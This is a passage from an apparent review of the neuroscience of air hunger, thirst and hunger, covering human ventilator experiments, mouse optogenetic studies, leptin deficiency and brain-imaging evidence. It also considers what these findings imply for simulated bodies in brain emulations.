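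Heart-lung transplant patients have the opposite pattern. The operation cuts the nerves to the lungs and leaves those to the chest wall intact. When experimenters raised five patients' carbon dioxide by about 10 mmHg and roughly doubled the size of each breath, the patients felt some relief, but less than healthy people did. *Air Hunger* takes the comparison to mean that the lungs provide most of the relief and the chest wall a smaller part. Later work found that some nerve supply to transplanted lungs grows back, so even the smaller part may not come entirely from the chest wall.

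Recordings from cats give more direct evidence of the mechanism. Eldridge and Chen removed the upper part of the brain, paralysed the cats and recorded from single neurons in the midbrain. In the example that *Air Hunger* reproduces, a neuron was silent while the ventilator ran and fired only when the experimenters paused it. After they cut both vagus nerves, the neuron fired whether or not the ventilator was running. Nerve-cooling tests suggested that the signal silencing the neuron came from slowly adapting stretch receptors, which keep firing as long as the lungs stay inflated.

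In a related recording from the thalamus of a cat without a cortex, neurons were quiet at the start of a pause in ventilation. They began firing about midway through, and fired more as carbon dioxide rose and the breathing command strengthened. Similarly, a person who starts a breath hold with low carbon dioxide feels no urge to breathe at first, then a steadily growing one. A cat without a cortex may feel nothing, so these recordings show a signal with the properties expected of air hunger but cannot show that it is felt.

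*Lung afferent activity*, a review of the sensors in the lungs, agrees that the slowly adapting receptors are probably the ones that relieve air hunger. The evidence is indirect, according to the review, because the lungs and airways have at least nine kinds of sensor, and researchers can study the nerves almost only in animals and the sensations almost only in people. They therefore cannot yet match any one sensor to any one feeling.

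Some human results do not fit this account well. In the 1960s Guz arranged for an anaesthetist to block the vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves of two colleagues, Noble and John Widdicombe, at the base of the skull. If the vagus nerves carry a relief signal, blocking them should have made breath holding harder. Instead, Noble held his breath for 230 seconds, against 100 normally, and turned blue. Widdicombe, who breathed pure oxygen first, went from 110 seconds to 215. He also rebreathed carbon dioxide up to 70 mmHg, far beyond the usual limit of tolerance, without the usual distress, before Guz stopped the test for safety.

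One reason may be that the glossopharyngeal nerves carry signals from the carotid bodies, so blocking them removed part of the drive to breathe. But high oxygen quietens the carotid bodies anyway, and Widdicombe's breath holds on high oxygen still almost doubled when the nerves were blocked. Other fibres in the vagus nerves may add to the discomfort. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right because it had two subjects and blocked both pairs of nerves together.

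*Physiology News* disagrees with both sides of this dispute. It cites studies of people who had lost the nerves from their lungs or carotid bodies and concludes that the loss barely affects how long they can hold a breath. It suggests looking at other explanations, such as relaxation of the diaphragm at the end of a hold. *Physiology of nitrogen* reviews evidence that breath holds last far longer without the carotid bodies. The disagreement is mainly about what ends a breath hold, which may differ from what makes one unpleasant. The experiments with fixed breathing and regular ratings are better evidence on air hunger, and they show clear relief from larger breaths.

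Larger breaths add comfort only up to a point, at least when people have to make them with their own muscles. *Effects of voluntary changes in breathing frequency on respiratory comfort* describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers breathed at various set levels while their carbon dioxide stayed at 50 Torr. Discomfort was lowest at the level they would have chosen naturally and rose above and below it. The volunteers rated discomfort in general, which was probably mostly air hunger below their natural level and mostly effort above it.

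### Delay and adaptation

Air hunger changes more slowly than the signals that cause it. In one set of experiments, researchers abruptly changed the size of ventilator breaths in six healthy people while keeping carbon dioxide and oxygen constant. Lung stretch receptors respond fully on the first breath, but ratings of air hunger, averaged over 30 such changes, took longer to settle. *Air Hunger* attributes the delay to processing in the brain that smooths out quick changes.

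Changes in carbon dioxide take longer still to have their full effect, partly because the gas must alter the acidity of the brain tissue around the central chemoreceptors. After a sudden step in carbon dioxide, air hunger moves towards its new level with a time constant of about 50 seconds. If the old rating is A₀ and the rating it will settle at is A₁, the rating after t seconds is roughly

A(t) = A₁ + (A₀ − A₁) × e^(−t/50).

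The change in air hunger is 63% complete after 50 seconds and 95% complete after two and a half minutes, so Chapman and colleagues averaged carbon dioxide over 60 seconds before comparing it with the ratings. A single carbon dioxide reading can be misleading because the person may be about to feel much worse, or may still be in distress after the level has returned to normal.

The threshold can shift over days. Four patients who depended on ventilators had a resting end-tidal PCO2 of only 27 Torr because their machines gave them more air than they needed. Over one to three days, researchers raised the resting level to 41 Torr by slowly adding carbon dioxide to the air, while keeping the size and rate of the breaths constant. They also gave brief tests with extra carbon dioxide before, during and after this period. Once the patients had adapted, a given rating of air hunger required a PCO2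 about 15 Torr higher than before, so the threshold in the formula had risen by about as much as the resting level.

So a sudden rise to 41 Torr was a large stimulus for these patients before they adapted, although it is close to the normal resting level for most people. Whether a person finds a given level comfortable or distressing can depend on what their brain is used to.

The adaptation may not work as well when carbon dioxide rises from normal to high. The patients went from an unusually low level to a normal one. Crosby, Talbot and colleagues (2003), in *Respiratory effects in humans of a 5-day elevation of end-tidal PCO2 by 8 Torr*, kept ten healthy people 8 Torr above normal for five days. Their breathing showed no major adaptation, and it responded to a brief rise in carbon dioxide as strongly as before. This does not contradict the result in the patients, because breathing is not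 the same as air hunger and these people were free to breathe more. But it would be rash to assume that a few days at an abnormally high level would make it comfortable.

### People who feel no air hunger, and the rival explanations

Congenital central hypoventilation syndrome is a rare disorder in which breathing does not increase in response to carbon dioxide. Shea, Andres and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory sensations in subjects who lack a ventilatory response to CO2*, studied five patients aged 8 to 17. The patients reported no discomfort when they inhaled carbon dioxide or when they held their breath for as long as they could, which was much longer than other children their age could.

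When three of the patients exercised heavily, however, their breathing increased nearly as much as that of healthy children, and all three reported something like shortness of breath. So they could have an unpleasant sensation of breathing, but carbon dioxide did not produce it.

Shea and colleagues saw two ways to explain this. Air hunger and the breathlessness of exercise might both come from corollary discharge. The patients would then feel no air hunger from carbon dioxide, because it does not strengthen their breathing command, but would feel breathless during exercise, which does strengthen it. Alternatively, signals from the chemoreceptors might reach the forebrain by a path that bypasses the breathing centres, and the patients might lack those signals. Their breathlessness during exercise would then need a separate source, such as signals from the limbs or from the brain regions that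 control movement.

The corollary discharge account is simpler, but these patients' cases cannot show which account is right. If their chemoreceptors do not work, or do not connect to the brain, both accounts predict that carbon dioxide will cause no discomfort. A better test would be a patient with working chemoreceptors whose signals reach the brain but do not produce a breathing command. If air hunger comes from the command, that patient should not feel it.

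Moosavi and colleagues' experiment is more informative on this point. While carbon dioxide drove the volunteers' breathing at about 49 Torr, partial paralysis increased their air hunger even though they moved as much air as before. A direct signal from the chemoreceptors should have changed little, but the motor command had to become stronger to make the weakened muscles move the same amount of air.

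Recordings from the cats provide further support. In *Respiratory-Associated Firing of Midbrain and Thalamic Neurons*, Eldridge, Chen and Wagner describe midbrain neurons that fired steadily or irregularly when carbon dioxide was low. Some of these neurons began to fire in time with the breathing rhythm when the experimenters strengthened the breathing command by stimulating a nerve from the carotid region. The experimenters had already cut the vagus nerves, so the rhythm did not come from the lungs. It most likely came from the breathing networks in the brainstem, as it would if the neurons were receiving a copy of the command.

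If the same drive produces both breathing and air hunger, people whose breathing responds strongly to carbon dioxide should also feel air hunger at lower levels of the gas. In the 1996 experiment, however, neither the threshold for air hunger nor the limit of tolerance correlated well with the strength of the breathing response. People may differ in how strongly the forebrain responds to a given command, or in how they use a rating scale, and either difference would weaken the correlation. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to treat breathing as a reliable measure of distress.

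If the account is right, high carbon dioxide is only one cause of air hunger. Anything that strengthens the brainstem's command to breathe without a matching movement of the lungs could also cause it, both in a living brain and in an emulated one, if the emulation can feel anything.

Some researchers describe air hunger as the result of a comparison. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* outlines these "comparator" models, in which discomfort grows when feedback from the lungs and chest falls short of what the brain's command to breathe should have produced. The models are compatible with corollary discharge and propose how the brain uses it. The cat recordings suggest that at least part of the comparison takes place below the cortex, since inflating the lungs silenced midbrain neurons in animals with no working cortex. It is unknown whether the human brain makes the comparison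 at the same level.

Predictive accounts depart further from the traditional picture by treating breathlessness as the brain's best estimate of the body's condition, based on incoming signals, expectations, mood and context. This could explain why two patients with equally damaged lungs can feel very different amounts of breathlessness. *Rethinking dyspnea* cites recordings in which brief blockages of breathing produced larger brain responses in patients with COPD than in healthy people, and the patients found the blockages more unpleasant. But these differences could also result from years of illness, and a brief blockage is not the same as high carbon dioxide. The article describes much of the evidence for predictive accounts as indirect.

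Two of the ventilator experiments limit how much expectation could explain. In the 1990 experiment, the paralysed volunteers' ratings followed changes in carbon dioxide that they did not know about. Bloch-Salisbury, Spengler and colleagues (1998), in *Self-control and external control of mechanical ventilation give equal air hunger relief*, found that people got as much relief whether they or an experimenter controlled the ventilator. If relief depended heavily on predicting the next breath, we would expect people to get more of it when they chose the breath themselves.

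Expectation may still change how strongly a person reacts to a given signal. One of Chapman and colleagues' patients, retested after surgery to remove a brain tumour, stopped before the experimenters had added any carbon dioxide, explaining, "I cannot breathe, so obviously I am breathless". Chapman and colleagues suspect that the restricted breathing had acted as a cue. But this is a single case in a patient recovering from brain surgery, and the bag may simply have given the patient too little air.

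## What produces thirst and hunger, and how unpleasant are they?

The thirst sensors in the front wall of the third ventricle (the lamina terminalis) respond to the chemistry of the blood. They are in two small organs, the subfornical organ and the vascular organ of the lamina terminalis. Both organs lie outside the blood–brain barrier, the tight lining of blood vessels that keeps most substances in the blood away from the brain's neurons, so their cells are in direct contact with those substances. Both send signals to the median preoptic nucleus, a group of neurons between them that combines the signals and passes them on to the rest of the brain.

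Salt stays mostly in the fluid outside cells, so when the blood becomes saltier, water leaves the sensor cells and they shrink. The shrinking opens channels in their membranes and makes them fire faster. Substances that enter the cells easily have little effect. *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality* (Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers raised volunteers' blood glucose to 20 mmol/L, at least four times its starting level, without making them thirstier.

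The sensors also respond to a loss of blood. When blood volume or pressure falls, the kidneys release an enzyme that leads to the production of angiotensin II, a hormone that travels through the blood to receptors in the two organs. *Neurochemical Aspects of the Role of Thirst in Body Fluid Homeostasis*, a review, cites recordings from rats in which 64% of neurons in the vascular organ responded to both strong salt solution and angiotensin II, so the two signals are partly combined within single cells. Blood volume has to fall by more than about 8–10% to cause thirst by itself. But a fall in volume also lowers the saltiness at which thirst begins and makes thirst rise more steeply as saltiness increases further, according to Hughes and colleagues.

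Studies of damage to these organs mostly support this picture. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ*, another review, describes dogs that drank less in response to a salt infusion after researchers had destroyed the vascular organ. Damage to the tissue around it abolished drinking in response to angiotensin II. But rats without a vascular organ drank more than normal when they hadn't been given salt, so the organ may restrain drinking as well as cause it.

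### How salty the blood must become

Physiologists measure saltiness as osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles, which is normally 275 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram (mOsm/kg). Hughes and colleagues pooled 12 trials with 167 participants, some healthy and some with diabetes or kidney disease. In nearly all the trials, researchers infused strong salt solution into a vein for two hours, which raised osmolality by about 20 mOsm/kg, while participants rated their thirst by marking a line. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings and took the osmolality at which it reached zero as the thirst threshold.

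The average threshold was 285.2 mOsm/kg, and above it thirst rose by 0.54 cm for each mOsm/kg. If P is the osmolality and T is the distance along the line in centimetres, then roughly

T = 0 when P is 285 or less,

T = 0.54 × (P − 285) when P is above 285.

On a 10 cm rating line, thirst would reach the top at a plasma osmolality of about 304 mOsm/kg, only 6.5% above the threshold for thirst. Carbon dioxide has to rise by about 21% to take a person from the first trace of air hunger to the limit of tolerance. This comparison slightly exaggerates how steeply thirst intensifies, because the top of a thirst scale usually means "very thirsty", not "I must stop now".

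Estimates of the rise in osmolality needed to cause thirst range from 1% to nearly 4%. *The Role of Water Homeostasis in Muscle Function and Frailty* states that a rise of 1–2% above 280 stimulates the sensors, which fits the pooled threshold well. *Hyponatremia in the intensive care unit* states that a rise of 5 to 10 mOsm/kg, or about 2–3.5%, is enough to cause thirst. *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*, a study of monkeys, cites a rise of about 10 before spontaneous drinking starts. These figures probably describe different stages of thirst. A fitted line detects thirst too faint for most people to mention, and people who notice their thirst may still not bother to get a drink.

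A person's threshold is very stable. When researchers retested eight people after six months, their thresholds had barely changed. Hormones can shift the threshold, though. In one study that Hughes and colleagues cite, it fell from 285.5 mOsm/kg before pregnancy to 275.5 late in pregnancy, and returned to its old value within ten weeks of the birth. As with carbon dioxide, a person can be uncomfortable at a normal reading. An osmolality of 283 would have caused no thirst before pregnancy, but late in pregnancy it would have produced a mark about 4 cm along the line, if the slope had stayed the same.

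### Why a drink works before the water arrives

Thirst ends before the gut has absorbed the water. Ryan (2018) argues in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* that the brain must therefore estimate how much water is on its way.

In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive* (2017), Allen, DeNardo and colleagues genetically marked the neurons that were active in mice after 48 hours without water, then recorded from the marked neurons in the median preoptic nucleus. When thirsty mice drank freely, the activity fell within about a minute. It did not fall when they licked an empty bottle. When the mice had to press a lever for each portion of water, the activity took many minutes to fall, and it fell more slowly still when each portion required six presses. The decline tracked how much water the mice had drunk, so it was not a response to seeing water or a sudden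 drop once they had had enough.

Much of the information that controls thirst comes from the mouth. *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2026) examines sham drinking, in which an animal drinks but its body absorbs no water. Sham drinking still suppressed thirst and rapidly quietened the thirst neurons, in proportion to the amount drunk, and the neurons stayed quiet for tens of minutes. Water had to pass through the mouth to produce this lasting effect, since licking or swallowing alone did not.

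When the animals drank this way repeatedly, the effect wore off. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relief is a learned prediction of how the body will soon be, which animals can unlearn. If an emulated animal could drink but its body model never lowered the salt reading, drinking might relieve its thirst only at first.

### Mice that work to switch thirst off

Because a mouse cannot rate its thirst, researchers use optogenetics to test whether it will avoid thirst or work to end it. They put a light-sensitive channel into chosen neurons, then make those neurons fire by shining light through a fibre in the brain. This can give a well-hydrated mouse the brain activity of a thirsty one.

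Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, used this kind of stimulation on both hunger and thirst neurons. They paired the stimulation with particular cues, such as a flavour or a place, and then let the mice choose. The mice learned to avoid cues paired with activation of either set of neurons. "Negative valence" in the title means that an animal treats a state as something to avoid.

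Avoidance is fairly weak evidence, since a mouse may leave a place for many reasons. Allen and colleagues ran a stronger test. They stimulated the marked thirst neurons continuously, 20 times a second, and gave the mice a lever that stopped the stimulation for 20 seconds. Over several half-hour sessions, five mice learned to press the lever vigorously. They kept pressing to the end of each session and pressed more when the stimulation was faster. Five control mice, in which the researchers had marked neurons active during ordinary life in the cage, did not learn to press it.

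*The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test on all three parts of the circuit. Mice pressed to pause stimulation an average of 134 times when it was in the vascular organ, 169 times for the subfornical organ and 850 times for the median preoptic nucleus. The higher figure makes sense if the median preoptic nucleus combines signals from both organs, but the light may also have reached a different number of neurons in each part.

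Both teams conclude that thirst drives behaviour at least partly because it is unpleasant and drinking reduces it. The neurons' natural activity fits this conclusion, since it is high in a thirsty mouse and falls as the mouse drinks. Artificial stimulation only crudely copies thirst, however. It makes many neurons fire together at a rate the researchers choose, and it continues however much the mouse drinks, so it may be more unpleasant than natural thirst.

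A strong drive to drink can also occur without signs that it is unpleasant, so it is not proof of distress, even in a living mouse. Leib and colleagues stimulated the fibres that run from the median preoptic nucleus to three other regions, and the mice drank greedily in each case. They avoided stimulation of the pathways to the paraventricular hypothalamus and the lateral hypothalamus, but not of the one to the paraventricular thalamus. They would not press a lever to stop stimulation of any of the three.

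### How the brain detects a shortage of food

Hunger depends on more signals than thirst does, and those signals act over very different periods. Many of them act on AgRP neurons in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus. These neurons are named after agouti-related protein, one of the substances they release.

Leptin is a hormone from fat cells, and its level in the blood rises with the amount of stored fat. It quietens the AgRP neurons, as does insulin, which the pancreas releases mainly after meals. Ghrelin, a hormone that the empty stomach releases, excites them. During a meal, stretching of the stomach, nutrients in the intestine and hormones from the gut wall help to quieten them, partly through the vagus nerve. The neurons are therefore most active in an animal that has little fat and has not eaten for some time.

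AgRP neurons become less active before a meal restores these signals, although physiologists long assumed that they kept firing until then. In 2015, three groups recorded from the neurons in awake mice and found that activity dropped within seconds when a hungry mouse saw or smelled food, often before it had taken a bite. Hormones cannot change that fast, so the drop must come from other neurons. If the mouse does not get to eat, the AgRP neurons start firing again within minutes.

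The most likely explanation is that the sight of food quiets AgRP neurons because it predicts a meal. Calories in the gut then keep them quiet. If no calories arrive, leptin and ghrelin are still at fasting levels and drive the neurons as before. Thirst neurons also respond in anticipation, but only once water is in the mouth, and their response tracks how much is drunk.

This was puzzling, because neurons that fall silent before a meal seem unlikely to drive eating. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) tested whether the earlier firing was enough to make mice eat. They used light to stimulate AgRP neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then stopped and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake in the next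 hour from 0.14 g to 0.34 g.

Longer stimulation had more effect, up to about 30 minutes. If F₀ is the amount a mouse eats without stimulation and F∞ is the most that stimulation can make it eat, the amount after t minutes of stimulation was close to

F(t) = F₀ + (F∞ − F₀) × (1 − e^(−kt)),

where k sets how quickly the effect builds up. Something downstream of the AgRP neurons seems to fill up as they fire and to empty slowly afterwards. When Chen and colleagues waited 30 minutes between the stimulation and the food, the mice ate only modestly less.

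The same procedure did not work for thirst. Stimulating neurons in the subfornical organ for an hour before water was available had no effect on later drinking, although stimulating them while water was available made the mice drink at once. Thirst in these mice lasted only as long as the neurons fired, whereas hunger continued for half an hour or more after the hunger neurons stopped firing.

### Is hunger unpleasant, or does it make food better?

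Chen and colleagues also let mice press a lever to stop the stimulation of their AgRP neurons, but the mice did not use it. Betley and colleagues had already found the same. Mice will, however, work hard to silence thirst neurons.

Mice will even work to switch AgRP neurons on. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, each lever press gave five seconds of stimulation. Mice that had learned the task with food nearby pressed many times, and kept pressing after the researchers took the food away, but mice trained without food pressed no more than control mice did. So the firing is not pleasant in itself, and the mice trained with food seem to have learned that it went with a better meal.

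A test with flavours supports this. The researchers gave mice two calorie-free gels, strawberry and orange, and found out which one each mouse liked less. On four days, they stimulated the mouse's AgRP neurons for half an hour before giving it that gel. Afterwards the mice preferred the flavour they had liked less.

More recent work connects the effect to dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to learn about rewards. *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reports that activating AgRP neurons increased the dopamine response to food in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. It did not increase the response to a plastic laboratory tube. The response to chocolate-flavoured pellets was modest when the mice first encountered them and grew after they had eaten some. Hunger therefore seems to raise the value of things the animal already knows are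 food.

These findings need not conflict with Betley and colleagues' report that mice avoid cues linked with AgRP activity. Timing explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues stimulated the neurons before the mice ate and then stopped, which matches the neurons' natural activity. Mice may come to like a flavour more if it follows the firing and less if it accompanies it. An unpleasant state can also make its relief more rewarding.

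It is harder to explain why mice would not press to stop an unpleasant state. Pressing may have brought them no relief. If hunger continues for half an hour after the AgRP neurons stop firing, a short pause in the stimulation would leave the mouse as hungry as before, with no reason to press again. None of these experiments tested this directly. Alternatively, AgRP activity may be only mildly unpleasant, and most of the misery of real starvation may come from other things, such as weakness, cold or low blood sugar. In either case, the evidence that thirst is unpleasant for a mouse is much stronger than the evidence that hunger is.

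### A body that seems to be starving

A person can be desperately hungry without any shortage of energy. In congenital leptin deficiency, a very rare inherited disorder, mutations in the leptin gene leave a person with no working leptin, the hormone that normally signals how much fat the body has stored. The brain therefore responds as it would to starvation, even if the fat stores are enormous. Affected children are intensely hungry from an early age and gain weight very fast. Puberty and menstruation may also fail to occur, as often happens in people who are starving.

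Replacing leptin has a large effect on body weight. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* describes two women aged 27 and 24 who had undetectable leptin and intense hunger. After a year of injections of metreleptin, a manufactured form of leptin, one sister's body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) had fallen from 59 to 38 and the other's from 60 to 48, and menstruation had resumed. *Response to long-term pharmacological management of metreleptin in a patient* (O’Meara Novoa, Reyes Cajicá and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patient's weight fell from 154 kg to 64 kg over about four years.

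Neither report had a control group, but the change was so large that other explanations are unlikely. Willpower does not seem to work. According to *Management of Childhood Obesity*, patients with this disorder have not responded to weight-loss programmes or psychotherapy, but metreleptin greatly reduces their preoccupation with food, so they eat less.

The brain also responds to treatment long before the body is thin. *Long-Term Stabilization Effects of Leptin on Brain Functions in a Leptin-Deficient Patient* reports that an adolescent girl's hypothalamus and several reward areas responded differently to pictures of food only three days after treatment began. She can have lost very little fat by then, which suggests that leptin itself caused the change. However, this is a single case, and brain scans do not measure hunger.

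Extra leptin does not work as a general treatment for obesity. *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* explains that most people with obesity already have plenty of leptin and respond weakly to it. Leptin deficiency is relevant to simulated bodies because it separates the hunger signal from the need for food. These patients were hungry because their leptin level was near zero when it should have been high, and a body model that left leptin out would give a brain the same signal.

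### Mice without AgRP neurons

Researchers have killed AgRP neurons in adult mice by first making the neurons sensitive to a toxin. In some experiments the mice then stop eating altogether and would starve without help. However, *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that some, but not all, studies have found a fall in food intake.

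Even when mice stop eating after losing their AgRP neurons, loss of hunger may not be the main reason. AgRP neurons inhibit the parabrachial nucleus, among other targets, by releasing the transmitter GABA. This nucleus also receives signals of fullness and sickness from the gut, and it becomes overactive without the AgRP neurons. *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the missing GABA signal there, and the mice kept their appetite and weight despite having lost their AgRP neurons.

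So the mice probably refused food because AgRP neurons were no longer suppressing signals like those of fullness or nausea. If so, deleting these neurons would be a poor way to spare an animal from hunger, since it might replace hunger with another unpleasant state.

The age at which mice lose these neurons also matters. Mice that lose them as newborns survive and eat, presumably because the young brain adjusts. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that such mice did poorly in mazes where they had to remember where food was, but performed normally in a water maze and in a test of learned fear. Their memory in general seemed intact, but they had trouble with tasks that used food as the reward.

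### How bad thirst and hunger are for people

Thirst is one of the most common complaints in intensive care. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2010 study of patients at high risk of dying, over 70% of whom reported thirst that was at least moderately distressing. By comparison, about 45% of ventilated patients report breathlessness. But the patients in the 2010 study were unusually ill, and some of what they reported may have been a dry mouth. Dry gas from a ventilator and drugs such as morphine can dry the mouth without making the blood saltier.

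Thirst can also make pain worse. The same review describes an experiment in which people felt pain more intensely when they were thirsty, but pain did not change their thirst.

The infusion trials are less useful for judging how severe thirst can become. They raise osmolality to about the level of moderate dehydration and stop after two hours, and the participants know they will soon have a drink. No comparable experiment has taken people to the limit of thirst, because severe dehydration kills. Most of what we know about how thirst feels after days without water comes from survivors' accounts.

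The best evidence on hunger comes from the Minnesota starvation experiment of 1944–45. To learn how to feed people in war-torn Europe, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues recruited 36 healthy young conscientious objectors. For 24 weeks the men ate about half their usual food while working and walking many miles a week, and they lost roughly a quarter of their body weight.

The men thought and talked about food constantly, and some began collecting cookbooks. Many became irritable, depressed and withdrawn, and they lost interest in sex. One cut off several of his fingers with an axe and could not say afterwards whether he had meant to. The hunger persisted for a time after the men could eat more again, and some still felt hungry after enormous meals.

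This was serious suffering, but it is difficult to say how much of it was hunger, because the men were also weak, cold, bored and far from home. They gave no ratings comparable to modern ratings of air hunger or pain. They had also volunteered and could leave, unlike most people who starve. The experiment shows most clearly that a shortage of food can dominate a person's thoughts for months, even when no single hour is unbearable.

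### Compared with air hunger

| | Air hunger | Thirst | Hunger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time to become strong | Seconds to minutes | Hours | Hours to days |
| Change in the blood, from threshold to top of scale | About 9 mmHg of carbon dioxide | About 19 mOsm/kg | No single measure |
| Severity at its peak | Intolerable in experiments | Very strong, but the limit is untested | Severe, but seldom overwhelming at any one moment |
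| How long it can last | Minutes if breathing stops, days if breathing is only restricted | Days | Weeks to months |
| First relief | A few breaths | A few minutes' drinking | A meal, but much longer after starvation |

Air hunger is the most unpleasant of the three at its known worst, since volunteers reach the most they can tolerate within minutes. Nobody has produced anything like this with hunger in the laboratory. Healthy people regularly go a day without food for religious reasons, but hardly anyone would choose to spend a few minutes at the limit of air hunger.

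Duration changes the comparison between air hunger and hunger. If intensity is multiplied by time, three minutes of air hunger at 10 out of 10 comes to 0.5 rating-hours, and a day of hunger at 3 out of 10 comes to 72, more than a hundred times as much. Yet most people would surely prefer the day of hunger. Either the highest ratings should carry far more weight, or people judge an experience mainly by its worst moments. This calculation is a poor guide to which state is worse, but it shows why mild hunger or thirst deserves attention in a simulated body that runs for months.

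Thirst and hunger come on slowly mostly because the body changes slowly. *Hyponatremia in the intensive care unit* states that thirst appears within one to two hours after osmolality rises. But in the infusion trials, thirst followed osmolality closely as it rose, so much of that delay is probably the time salt takes to build up. The brain can respond much faster. Mice began to drink soon after the light came on, and only a minute of firing in their AgRP neurons was enough to change how much they ate. A living animal usually has hours to find water before its thirst becomes severe. If an emulated brain can feel thirst, and its body model starts with a salt reading of 310, it would not have those hours.

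## Which parts of the brain are needed to feel these states?

A brain region can be active during a feeling without the feeling depending on it. Someone short of air also becomes anxious, tenses the chest and wonders when the feeling will end, and a scanner records the activity behind all of this. To find out whether air hunger depends on a region, researchers have to study people or animals who have lost that region.

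Evidence from brain damage can also mislead. If losing a region abolishes air hunger, that region may produce the feeling, or it may only carry signals to the region that does. If the feeling survives, other regions may have taken over, which is more likely when the damage came early in life or developed slowly. A region that is clearly needed may still not be enough by itself, which matters when emulating only part of a brain.

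### Scans of air hunger and thirst

Researchers usually produce air hunger in a scanner by raising carbon dioxide, but the gas also changes the scanner's signal. Functional MRI detects changes in blood flow and oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use, and the signal rises. Carbon dioxide widens blood vessels all over the brain. Ciumas, Rheims and Ryvlin (2022), in *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans*, explain that this raises the signal strongly across the whole brain while its use of oxygen barely changes.

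Let N be the change in a region's neural activity, P the change in carbon dioxide and S the change in the signal. Then roughly

S = aN + bP,

where a and b are constants for that region. In a simple carbon dioxide experiment N and P rise together, so S does not show how much the neurons contributed. If carbon dioxide is the same in two conditions, its contribution cancels when researchers subtract one scan from the other.

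Liotti, Brannan and colleagues (2001), in *Brain responses associated with consciousness of breathlessness (air hunger)*, used this design with positron emission tomography (PET), which also depends on blood flow. Nine healthy volunteers inhaled carbon dioxide through either a face mask or a mouthpiece at different times. Their end-tidal PCO2 was the same with both, but they felt significantly more air hunger with the mask. This increase in air hunger was associated with more activity in the cingulate cortex, the insula, the amygdala (a region involved in fear), parts of the temporal lobe, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the midbrain. Activity in these areas also correlated with the volunteers' ratings of breathlessness.

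Some of this activity could be a response to the mask itself, which touches the face and may feel confining. But carbon dioxide cannot explain the difference. The active areas range from the midbrain to the cortex, so the scans alone give no reason to place the feeling at one level rather than the other.

The evidence from brain scans for the insula's role in air hunger is weaker than it first looks. *Air Hunger* compiles 16 scan studies of breathing discomfort, and all of them found activity in the insula, but only three induced air hunger. In the other 13, people breathed against a resistance, which mainly produces a sense of effort.

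Scanners are also worse at detecting activity in the brainstem than in the cortex, so a brainstem region that shows no activity in a scan may still have been active. The brainstem's nuclei are tiny and lie close to large arteries and pulsing fluid. Researchers can remove some of the resulting noise statistically, but breathing causes both the noise and the activity they are looking for, so Ciumas and colleagues warn that the correction may hide real activity. In one early study that they describe, researchers blurred their images over 15 mm and reported no brainstem activity when five men breathed deeply on purpose. A later study of deliberate hard breathing used a 6 mm blur and found activity in the medulla.

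In *Conditioned respiratory threat in the subdivisions of the human periaqueductal gray*, Faull, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016) used a very strong 7-tesla scanner to get a sharper picture of the periaqueductal gray, a small region around the fluid channel of the midbrain that helps to organise responses to threats in animals. Eighteen healthy people learned that one shape was always followed by resistance to their breathing, another half the time, and a third never. The next day they saw the shapes again in the scanner. They rated their anxiety at 48 out of 100 with the first shape and 4 with the safe one. Activity also rose with the first shape in the ventrolateral column, one of the strips of cells that make up the region. During the resistance itself, the signal fell in a neighbouring strip, the lateral column.

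An ordinary scan would probably have merged the two columns. But the finding is about effort and the expectation of it, and neither column's activity followed people's anxiety ratings. Amygdala activity also fell during the resistance, whereas Liotti and colleagues found that it rose during air hunger. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different kinds of discomfort and different scanners, but the difference is a reason for caution in applying results from resistances to air hunger.

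Patients with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome feel no air hunger from carbon dioxide. In a study that Ciumas and colleagues cite, these patients and healthy people breathed air with only 10% oxygen. The brain signal changed similarly in both groups in the medulla and hypothalamus, but differently in the midbrain, the thalamus and regions involved in emotion. This would fit air hunger arising above the medulla. But the patients have had the disorder since birth, and it may have changed their brains in other ways.

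Thirst is easier to study because experimenters can produce it with salt instead of carbon dioxide. In PET scans that Denton's group published in 1999, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the periaqueductal gray rose with the amount of sodium in volunteers' blood. Cingulate activity dropped within minutes once they had drunk their fill. The same happened in the thirsty man whose scans Denton and colleagues published later, although the region containing his salt sensors stayed active. Cingulate activity therefore follows the feeling of thirst more closely than activity in the sensor region does. The cingulate cortex might produce the feeling, or the urge to find water, which ends at the same moment.

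### Three patients with insular tumours

The best direct evidence on the insula and air hunger comes from Chapman and colleagues, who tested two men and a woman aged 38 to 45, each with a low-grade glioma (a slow-growing brain tumour) in one insula. The patients took the team's stepwise carbon dioxide test before surgery and at least five months after it.

| Patient | Tumour | Rise in air hunger before surgery (% of scale per mmHg) | After surgery |
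|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right insula, extending to the amygdala | No air hunger reported | Stopped before any carbon dioxide was added |
| 2 | Left insula and frontal lobe | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| 3 | Left insula | 4.3 | 0.9 |

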